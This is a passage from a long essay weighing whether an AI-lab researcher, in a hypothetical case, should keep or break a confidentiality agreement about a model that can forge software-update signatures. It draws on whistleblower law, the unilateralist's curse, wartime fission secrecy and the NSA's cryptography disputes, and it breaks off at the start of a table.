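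Google gave way in part. By early November it had removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. By December 1 the company was also considering amending the old contracts, according to Steinhorn. Steinhorn's account relies mainly on Liguori and on employees who support a union at the London office.

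An assurance like this protects people less than a release would. It does not help current employees, whom Google could still discipline for criticism. English courts can sometimes hold a company to a clear assurance that people have relied on, but a former employee would have to make that argument after Google had gone back on its assurance. A signed amendment would settle the matter in advance.

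Liguori told Steinhorn that no other leading AI company has such a restrictive clause. That is hard to check, because most of these contracts are private. In January 2026, a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scored AI companies out of ten for their public positions on whether such agreements can block safety whistleblowing. Google and OpenAI scored seven, Anthropic scored ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero. A company can evidently score well even if its contract bans criticism for life.

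### Where the law overrides the contract

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which the public cannot read. Employers must mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement or refer there to a policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee.

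The immunity doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The employee must also suspect that someone has broken the law, so a report of a dangerous but lawful model may fall outside it. The section protects her from trade-secret claims but doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let an insurer's claim go ahead against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity. Even a researcher who is entitled to the immunity may therefore have to fight part of a lawsuit to establish it.

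Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, restrains the employer. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC had no evidence that the warning had silenced anyone. The rule also covers privately held companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources.

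OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024. They alleged that the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made staff keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards Congress created for people who report securities violations. OpenAI told senators that month that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Warren's office asked in a letter which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint.

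The rule protects only contact with one regulator about one kind of wrongdoing. An AI company that misled its investors about safety tests might have broken securities law, but one that told them honestly about a reckless plan probably would not have.

British law can reach further. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A danger to someone's health or safety can be enough, even if nobody has broken the law. But the conditions are stricter if she goes to the press instead of her employer or a regulator.

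Section 43J would not necessarily have protected Liguori. It covers disclosures of information, which English courts require to contain enough facts to tend to show the wrong in question. Her opinion that Google should not supply armies would probably not meet that test, but evidence that Google had ignored a legal duty might. The DeepMind clause could therefore be void for some warnings about dangerous models and still apply to most moral criticism. Even so, the Human Rights Act 1998 generally bars an English court from blocking publication of such criticism before a trial unless Google is likely to win.

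Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a firm that surveyed oil wells found that a client's well ran under a neighbour's land, and told the neighbour. The client sued for breach of confidence. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because it would not enforce a promise to conceal what might be a crime. In January 2022, a California judge found that Google's confidentiality agreements were too broad and broke state labour law (The Washington Post, *California judge rules Google's confidentiality agreements break labor law*, 2022). A Google employee had argued that the agreements barred him from even describing his job to potential employers.

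Public policy is a less dependable protection than a statute because a judge weighs it after the disclosure, on the facts of the case. It is strongest when the secret is a crime and much weaker when the company is doing something dangerous but legal, which is common in AI.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

A void clause stays in the contract, and the employee who reads it may not know that it is void. Even if she suspects it is, she can only find out for certain by speaking and seeing whether the company sues. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one DeepMind employee: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Lawyers may also have unthinkingly copied the clause from an old template, but it would have the same effect on a nervous employee.

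There is good evidence of this effect from non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to study these clauses in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce such clauses, and many gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer. Workers' beliefs about whether they would be sued helped predict who gave this reason. The study didn't cover speech, but a researcher deciding whether to criticise a former employer faces a similar calculation and may have less to gain personally.

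OpenAI banned employees from mentioning its exit agreements, so they could not compare terms, warn new recruits or publicly ask whether the clauses were legal. The threat of cancelling their equity worked for years, although OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's.

Liguori argues from her own experience in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that people think they are more restricted than they really are. She is probably right about criticism, especially after Google's retreat. Applying the same lesson to confidential test results would be risky, because Google has given no sign that it would let former staff publish them.

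### What Judith could publish

Nothing in the facts of Judith's case suggests that her agreement has a non-disparagement clause. She could safely publish this sentence: "Device makers should follow the government's advice and move to newer kinds of digital signature as soon as they can." It repeats public advice and reveals nothing about her employer. If she added that she couldn't explain why she was so worried, she would be hinting at what she knows. Leaving out her evidence keeps the sentence safe, but it also means that a device maker that has already ignored the government has no new reason to act.

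She could not safely publish the sentence "My company has an unreleased model that can forge the signature on a software update for about $40,000." The sentence gives no method, but it discloses a confidential result. The company could dismiss her and sue for breach of contract. It could also argue that the result is a trade secret, since the result is useful to a rival even without the method. Prosecution for theft would be unlikely. Leaving out the company's name might not help her much, since few companies have such a model and her team has only six people.

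Her single page is company property, so she should not photograph it or email it home. She can consult a lawyer, and the trade-secret immunity would cover showing the lawyer the page to report a suspected violation of law. If she thinks the company misled investors by publishing a safety policy it doesn't follow, she can tell the SEC, and the company cannot legally use her contract to stop her. Newer whistleblower statutes written for AI companies may give her other ways to report.

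If she worked in London, she could also rely on section 43J, provided she reasonably believed that forged updates endangered people, for example by disabling medical devices. In America, the trade-secret immunity would protect her more clearly if she told the SEC about a broken promise to investors than if she told the government's cybersecurity agency that the signatures could be forged, because a weakness in a signature is not a violation of law.

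## The view that the agreement should be kept

Judith's contract allows her to disclose some things, but not that her company's model can forge signatures. People who hold the first of the three views think she should respect that limit even if every approved channel fails and she is sure nobody would trace a leak to her. Few writers defend this view without exceptions, and even the political theorist Rahul Sagar, whose work supplies much of the best case for it, allows some.

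### The promise

Judith chose to take her job. Her company let her test an unreleased model because she had promised not to reveal what she found, and without the promise she would have found nothing. A promise of secrecy is also worth very little if it stops applying whenever the person who made it decides that others ought to know, since that is when the other party is relying on it.

Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, criticises Edward Snowden's disclosure of NSA surveillance programmes. He argues that a conscript may have good grounds for refusing an order that offends his conscience, but that an official who handles secrets volunteered to do so and should resign if he cannot accept the president's policies. The official's disobedience may also endanger other citizens, who had no say in it.

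Breaking such promises could also make AI companies harder to monitor, because a company that has suffered a leak will probably tell fewer people next time. Judith's team of six might shrink to two, and the company might show less to outside evaluators such as METR. This risk is real, though employers have an obvious reason to exaggerate it and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Who should decide

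Sagar's main argument is that, in a democracy, someone who leaks a secret takes over a decision that belongs to elected officials. Voters cannot debate the details of a secret programme without ruining it, so they elect people to decide for them and rely on courts and legislators to check those people. Sagar adds that a leak can leave the public with fewer choices. Suppose Americans learned from a leak that their government was listening to German leaders, debated it, and concluded that they approved. By then the Germans would have taken precautions. Similarly, once someone has posted a method for breaking encryption, it is pointless for the public to debate whether to keep it secret.

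This argument suits government secrets much better than company secrets, because nobody elected Judith's managers. A defender of the agreement can reply that legislatures wrote the laws on contracts and trade secrets and chose which disclosures to protect, so breaking the agreement still overrides a democratic decision. That is partly true, but Congress has never considered whether a company may keep secret a way to forge software updates, so the gap in the law is more likely an oversight than a choice.

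An individual also lacks some of the information needed to judge a disclosure. *When are leaks legitimate?* quotes the critic Jack Shafer's summary of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), in which Sagar argues that leaking should stay illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Judith knows a great deal about the attack, but she doesn't know whether the government already has the finding, whether a big phone maker is about to switch to safer signatures, or how many hospital machines could never make the switch. Any of these facts could change what it is wise to reveal. Her managers don't know most of them either, though, so her ignorance is a better reason to consult the government's cybersecurity agency than to tell nobody.

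### Information that is dangerous in itself

The arguments so far would apply to any secret, but *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gives a reason to keep secrets that could be dangerous if revealed. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In a "data hazard", the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an "idea hazard", the general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the rest. Showing that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which someone points to a danger that is already public. An attacker has many options and limited time, so a list of the defenders' worst fears helps him choose where to start.

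Judith's code is clearly a data hazard, and her single page is an idea hazard because a criminal group would learn from it that forging updates is possible and affordable. This is probably the best reason for her to withhold the page as well as the code.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy backfire. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Press reports of the codebreaking pause may have had a similar effect on rival laboratories. Bostrom expressly does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits. His categories can help Judith identify the harms that speaking might cause, but she would still have to weigh them against the possible harms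 of staying silent.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of careful, well-meaning people can be much more likely to release a dangerous finding than any one of them. Suppose ten researchers can each publish the same finding, which would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing.

1. Each researcher stays silent with probability 0.9.
2. If they judge independently, all ten stay silent with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 35%.
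3. The chance that at least one of them publishes is the remaining 65%.

If n people can each release a finding, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly favouring release, the chance of wrongful release is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, that chance is 47% for a team of six, like Judith's. To keep it to 10% for a team of ten, each person would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

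In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the unilateralist's curse after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each person estimates the value of acting with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Mistakes are therefore common when an action is slightly harmful and rare when it would be a disaster. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and with four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

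The three philosophers suggest several remedies. People can pool what they know, although sometimes the dispute is about whether to share that information at all. Someone who cannot consult the others can ask whether she would still want to publish if she learned that she was the keenest of everyone able to. Her choice only matters if the rest hold back, so she should plan for that case. In one worked example, two people in this position should each act only if the benefit looks larger than about half a standard deviation, and four people only if it looks larger than a full one. A group can also leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, even if its members still disagree. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they could discuss the risks together. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference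 the following February.

People in one laboratory rarely judge independently, because they read the same memos and answer to the same boss. If ten people always reached the same verdict, the chance of wrongful release would fall back to 10%, the same as for one person. If they did so half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 38%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful. Ten independent people with these odds would produce a majority for wrongful release less than once in 6,000 votes, while ten who always agree would do so once in ten. Judith's managers allow her to talk to her team, so she could ask her five colleagues whether device makers should see the single page. If all five said no, she would need to work out whether they had judged independently or were repeating their manager's view.

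The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a warning. If five people must approve a beneficial warning and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one stops it is 41%. With ten people it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Approval inside a company often works this way. Judith's page might have to get past her manager, the head of security, the lawyers, the press office and whoever deals with Washington. A rule that nobody may speak until everyone agrees is good at preventing a reckless release, but it can easily block a necessary warning too.

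The formula also assumes that release would be wrong, which is usually what people disagree about. If release would be right, it helps that many people can do it, since one of them probably will. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the hardest case, the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed a vote among his peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that went well than those that went badly.

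They also concede that if people already hesitate too much to act alone, telling them to hesitate more makes things worse. This concession is serious at AI companies, where staff can lose their jobs for speaking and, at some companies, could once have lost their shares. Those penalties probably already deter too many warnings. The curse is a much more persuasive reason for Judith to withhold her code, because one mistaken release would be permanent even if ten of her colleagues had correctly decided against it.

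### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

Supporters of restraint often cite the physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission from Hitler. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw that someone might build a bomb if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to help keep the work secret.

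In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, to say that he might soon propose a halt to publication. Joliot did not answer. In March the French group reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons. By then Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's own papers. Szilard's friends now cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would hold them back, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that it would work.

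Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected the private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a misleading press release had persuaded his group that the important facts were already public in America. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, attributes his refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* printed before all the Americans had joined. His refusal led Columbia to publish too, and most American work continued to appear for about another year.

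On April 22, 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the news led German scientists to write to the education ministry and the war office about uranium, and led the British physicist George Thomson to warn his own government. This is fairly good evidence that publication hastened the German programme, though it also alerted Germany's enemies. German chemists had discovered fission and might soon have raised the alarm without the article.

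Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and when Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, he asked them not to publish that either. The result mattered because a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the cheapest candidate. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist in his department, sided with Szilard. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he and his colleagues had stopped the publication of almost everything sensitive, without any government order.

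Historians disagree about whether withholding Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in graphite slowed Germany's nuclear work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the absorption of German graphite and concluded that carbon would not work as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argues that if Fermi's figure had appeared in print, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed."

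Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, think Germany could not have used the figure. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite contained about two to five times as much neutron-absorbing contamination, mostly boron, as the American graphites. The best American graphite came from an unusually pure oil by-product from Pennsylvania. Germany had imported American petroleum coke, the raw material for good graphite, until January 1940, a few months before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in 1941. In its February 1942 review of the programme, the German army acknowledged the contamination but thought it was practically impossible to make purer carbon.

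On this account, secrecy denied the Germans a clue that Hanle found for himself about a year later. Park and colleagues make a strong case about materials, but what German scientists would have demanded in 1940 if they had known that graphite could work is harder to know. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite that year. The episode is weak evidence that withholding the measurement slowed Germany, and somewhat better evidence that the French publication in 1939 sped it up.

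The physicists' decision to withhold fission research is also an awkward precedent for keeping a secrecy agreement, because they had signed nothing and were free to publish. While Szilard was trying to keep fission out of the journals, he and Albert Einstein were urging the American government to take it seriously. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had seen the same danger, first vowed to tell nobody, according to Bostrom and colleagues, but confided in his own colleagues when war broke out. For Judith, the closest equivalent would be to withhold the code from the public and tell the government about it, which her managers have refused to do.

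### Altman and the treaty drafters

Sam Altman made a version of the argument from authority in a podcast released on December 6, 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported that he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would "set the plan and the rules of engagement." Altman also expects many models around the world to become good enough at mathematics to find serious flaws in today's encryption, in which case secrecy would only give people time to replace it.

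Altman was talking about companies, but his argument also gives their employees a reason to stay silent, at least when the company has handed the decision to the government, which Judith's company hasn't done. National security is a reason for the government to have a say, but not for an intelligence agency to make the rules instead of Congress.

Some people want to restrict AI research far more broadly. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers research that would make the most advanced models more capable or cheaper to build. It also covers research on better AI chips, ways of training models on ordinary consumer hardware, and approaches to AI beyond machine learning. An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the body inspect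 it. They would have to prevent anyone from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

Such a treaty would bind researchers who had never promised secrecy, much as the "born secret" rule does for nuclear weapons. It would also address a weakness that Bostrom and colleagues point out in national secrecy laws, which is that the most optimistic country decides for everyone if each country decides for itself. But the treaty would need countries to trust one another more than Joliot trusted the other laboratories. The article doesn't mention codebreaking. It makes no exception for someone who publishes banned research to warn people about it, though merely reporting that a laboratory was doing such research would not seem to count as sharing it.

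### Promises made before anyone knew

Supporters argue that people sign confidentiality agreements precisely because nobody can list future secrets in advance. A new NSA analyst, for example, knows when she signs that she can't predict what she will learn. Supporters therefore reject the objection that Judith never agreed to hide a model's ability to forge signatures, which nobody knew about when she signed.

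This is a good reply when the surprise is an embarrassing product plan, but it is less convincing when the secret endangers other people. The phone owners whose updates someone might forge were not party to Judith's contract, and neither she nor her employer could agree to give up their safety for them. She also joined a company that had publicly promised to report such findings to the government. If her managers may drop that promise when it becomes inconvenient, they are in a poor position to insist that she keep her secrecy agreement.

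Resigning, as Sagar advises, would free Judith from taking part in something she thinks wrong, but she would still owe the company secrecy and would lose access to the people who could change its decision. A researcher who takes promises seriously would do better to ask, before she signs, for a written exception that lets her report serious dangers to a named government office. Judith could still ask for one now, though her managers would guess why.

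### Authorities that gain from silence

The people who enforce secrecy may benefit from it. Judith's managers have a product to release. The NSA both breaks codes and advises Americans on protecting their data, so a weakness nobody else knows about is useful to it. Christopher Soghoian told Democracy Now! that the government should give the public much clearer information about the recent discoveries.

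Sagar accepts much of this objection. He writes that Congress and the courts depend on the executive for the facts they need to check it, and that judges lack the expertise to second-guess its decisions. He thinks an independent panel would not solve the problem, because the public could not see its reasons either. He therefore calls it "untenable" to say that a secrecy pledge always makes whistleblowing wrong, and he accepts leaks that expose clear lawbreaking, under strict conditions. He thinks Snowden did not meet them, because all three branches of government had approved the surveillance. *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015), published by the same journal, accuses Sagar of caricaturing dissenters and barely mentioning Snowden's own words.

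There is some evidence that official channels work better than Sagar suggests. Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, points to the government panel that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012 it overturned the agency's decision completely in 27% of its cases and partly in another 41%. Officials also sometimes volunteer secrets. In the 1990s Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, disclosed a great deal about the nuclear weapons complex after decades of secrecy. In December 2026 the NSA told everyone to replace vulnerable encryption, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to exploit the weakness. These examples are a good reason to try an official channel first. But the panel hears appeals about particular secrets, not complaints from a company's staff, and it has no power over Judith's employer.

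Judith's timetable is a harder problem for this view. If she keeps her agreement, the board backs the managers and the filter fails, attackers could have the tool for most of a year before device makers finish switching to safer signatures. Supporters of the agreement can fairly reply that she expects the filter to fail but has not shown that it will. She has ten weeks to test it, and a failed test might persuade a board that had ignored her fears. If it didn't, the strictest supporters would still want her to say nothing, and would have to accept that strangers might be harmed as a result.

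## The view that the research should be published

People who hold the second view want Judith to publish her working code as well as the single page. They think no employer should be able to buy silence about a weakness in everybody's phone, though hardly anyone applies this to every secret. The view is most common among cryptographers, who have argued with governments about it for fifty years and usually won.

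### How openness catches mistakes

The classic defence of scientific openness is a 1942 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, which later editions call *The Normative Structure of Science*. One of the norms Merton said scientists profess is that findings are common property, so a discoverer gets credit for a result but no control over it. Another is "organized skepticism", the habit of testing every claim, no matter who made it. The second norm depends on the first, because nobody can test a result they haven't seen. Merton knew that commercial secrecy and patents conflicted with these norms, and an AI company's confidentiality agreement does too.

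Publishing research can expose its errors, as a recent case in cryptography shows. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind most of the newer encryption standards. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found the same error, and Chen withdrew the main claim. If an intelligence agency had discovered the algorithm and kept it secret, its own staff might have missed the error and steered a government away from good encryption.

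The two sets of AI results that became public in late 2026 also differ in whether outsiders can assess them. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30. Four days later, Goldwasser (2026) could report in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, and that it did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers. No outsider can make a similar assessment of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic kept back.

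Judith's result needs this kind of checking less than a proof does, because a forged signature either passes the test or fails it, and hers have passed three times. She could still be wrong about whether the attack works on real devices or how far the price might fall, but a few outside experts could check both without her publishing the code.

### Secret designs

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a set of rules for military ciphers in 1883. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. Many people need to know the design, and it is hard to replace after a leak, so a single defector could be disastrous for an army that relies on keeping it secret.

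Castro cites the Clipper Chip as a modern example. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while government agencies held a spare key. The NSA designed its cipher and kept the design secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out. Each call carried a block of data that let agents find the spare key. The check on that block was only 16 bits long, so after about 65,000 tries a computer could find a fake block that passed. The administration eventually abandoned the chip.

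Castro's other example is less encouraging. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The following year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had influenced the standard. Outsiders found the problem within about a year because the design was public, but some products kept using the method for years afterwards.

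Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to people who design systems, and it doesn't imply that someone who finds an attack should publish it. If phones are safe only while nobody else discovers what Judith knows, their signatures already fail Kerckhoffs's test. In that case, device makers should replace the signatures, and they could do so without her code.

### The NSA and the academics, 1977–81

Until the 1970s, most serious American work on cryptography took place inside the government. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, followed by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, developed public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. According to an essay published by CIRSD, a think tank on international relations, the national-security community had expected to keep control of the field. The NSA first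 tried to prevent publication, then to control standards, and in the 1990s turned to export controls.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional body that published much of this work, to warn that researchers who presented cryptography papers at international meetings might be breaking the arms-export rules. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, but the agency said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate committee later agreed. MIT stopped mailing out the paper by Rivest and his colleagues, which thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested, until its lawyers had looked into the matter. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but worried about two of his students, so Hellman read out the students' papers at a conference that October.

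In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. The government lifted both orders within months, after protests. That year the Justice Department privately advised the White House that using the arms-export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

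Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried negotiation. He was concerned that published research would help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones. He wanted some legal power over publication, but a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in 1981. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publishing them. If the agency objected and the author disagreed, an advisory committee would make a recommendation, which the author could ignore. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the agency had not shown that open research did any harm, and that even voluntary review would discourage people from entering the field.

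Some researchers did send in papers, and the NSA seldom objected. The scheme's weakness became clear in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had read aloud. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. But copies had already gone to reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, who posted it online. The leak does not seem to have caused lasting harm. This case is also the closest of these episodes to Judith's situation, because Xerox accepted a government request that Merkle, its employee, had no power to refuse.

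Supporters of openness won this dispute, and the public benefited greatly. Online shopping and banking depend on the mathematics that MIT hesitated to mail. Inman himself later changed his mind to some extent. He told Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, for the 2014 *Stanford* magazine article *Keeping Secrets*, that in hindsight he would have wanted good encryption to reach the market quickly, since foreign hackers had stolen so much from American companies. What the NSA lost in the meantime is harder to judge, because it doesn't disclose which messages it could no longer read. Most of these papers described new ways to protect information, whereas Judith's code is a way to attack a system that billions of people already use.

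### The hydrogen-bomb article

*United States v. The Progressive* is a harder test for openness, because the magazine wanted to explain how a weapon works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopedias, factory tours and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy excluded citizens from decisions about nuclear weapons and did not stop other countries from learning the design. The government learned of the article before it appeared and asked a court to block its publication.

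In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were historical, whereas this article contained technical ideas that could help a country build the bomb sooner, and that the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such injunctions. He accepted that the article was not a recipe, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort. But he thought wrongly allowing publication would be worse than wrongly infringing the magazine's cherished right to publish, because it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

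The case collapsed because the secret got out elsewhere. In May a researcher found reports on bomb design in the Los Alamos laboratory's public library, where officials had shelved them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then gave his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published its article that autumn.

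Supporters of openness often cite the Morland case to show that censorship is futile. It is fairly good evidence that a determined outsider can piece together a secret from public information, but much weaker evidence that publication was harmless, because a country that learned something useful from Morland would not have announced it. The design had also stayed out of print for 28 years after American physicists worked it out in 1951, although several other countries had discovered it independently by 1979.

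### Source code as speech

The dispute over export controls led to the best-known American case on publishing code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish the program and a paper explaining it. Officials replied that he needed an arms-export licence. They later dropped that requirement for the paper but not for the code, and in 1995 he sued.

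A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules because officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review. The dissenting judge thought code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

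*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew its decision a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but held that the law could restrict what the code does. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a program that forges software updates.

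Hellman, Morland and Bernstein had also made no promise to keep these particular results secret, yet the government wanted to restrict what they published. Their victories are strong arguments against a law that would silence independent cryptographers, but they give little support to an employee who signed a secrecy agreement, and even less to someone who, like Frank Snepp, signed one with an intelligence agency.

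### The objections of December 2026

The NSA's proposals to restrict AI codebreaking research revived the old dispute. Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, judged that mandatory clearances would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control encryption exports. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts insisted such controls would harm national security.

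Some of the critics' distrust comes from the NSA's double role in attack and defense. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Christopher Soghoian: "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." If the agency saw every finding first, it could use a weakness abroad before telling Americans to fix their own systems. Dual_EC_DRBG makes this a reasonable worry.

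When the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, it also said it was working with the companies to help them defend themselves against foreign spies who were targeting their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The threat of espionage is a fair reason to tighten security at a laboratory, but a much weaker reason to stop a university mathematician from using a commercial model to test a cipher.

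Most of the critics defended research but did not argue that every attack should be published. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports responsible disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, and accepts that people may need time to assess it and respond. She objects to slowing discovery itself. Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position in their joint statement. They argued that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but they restricted access to their findings and are making it harder for customers to use their models to develop new attacks. Someone who wants Judith to post her code is asking for much more than these experts did.

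### Does secrecy only delay?

Soghoian remarked that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, which implies that others will find whatever a laboratory hides. This has happened in some well-documented cases in cryptography.

| Discovery | First found in secret | First found in public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
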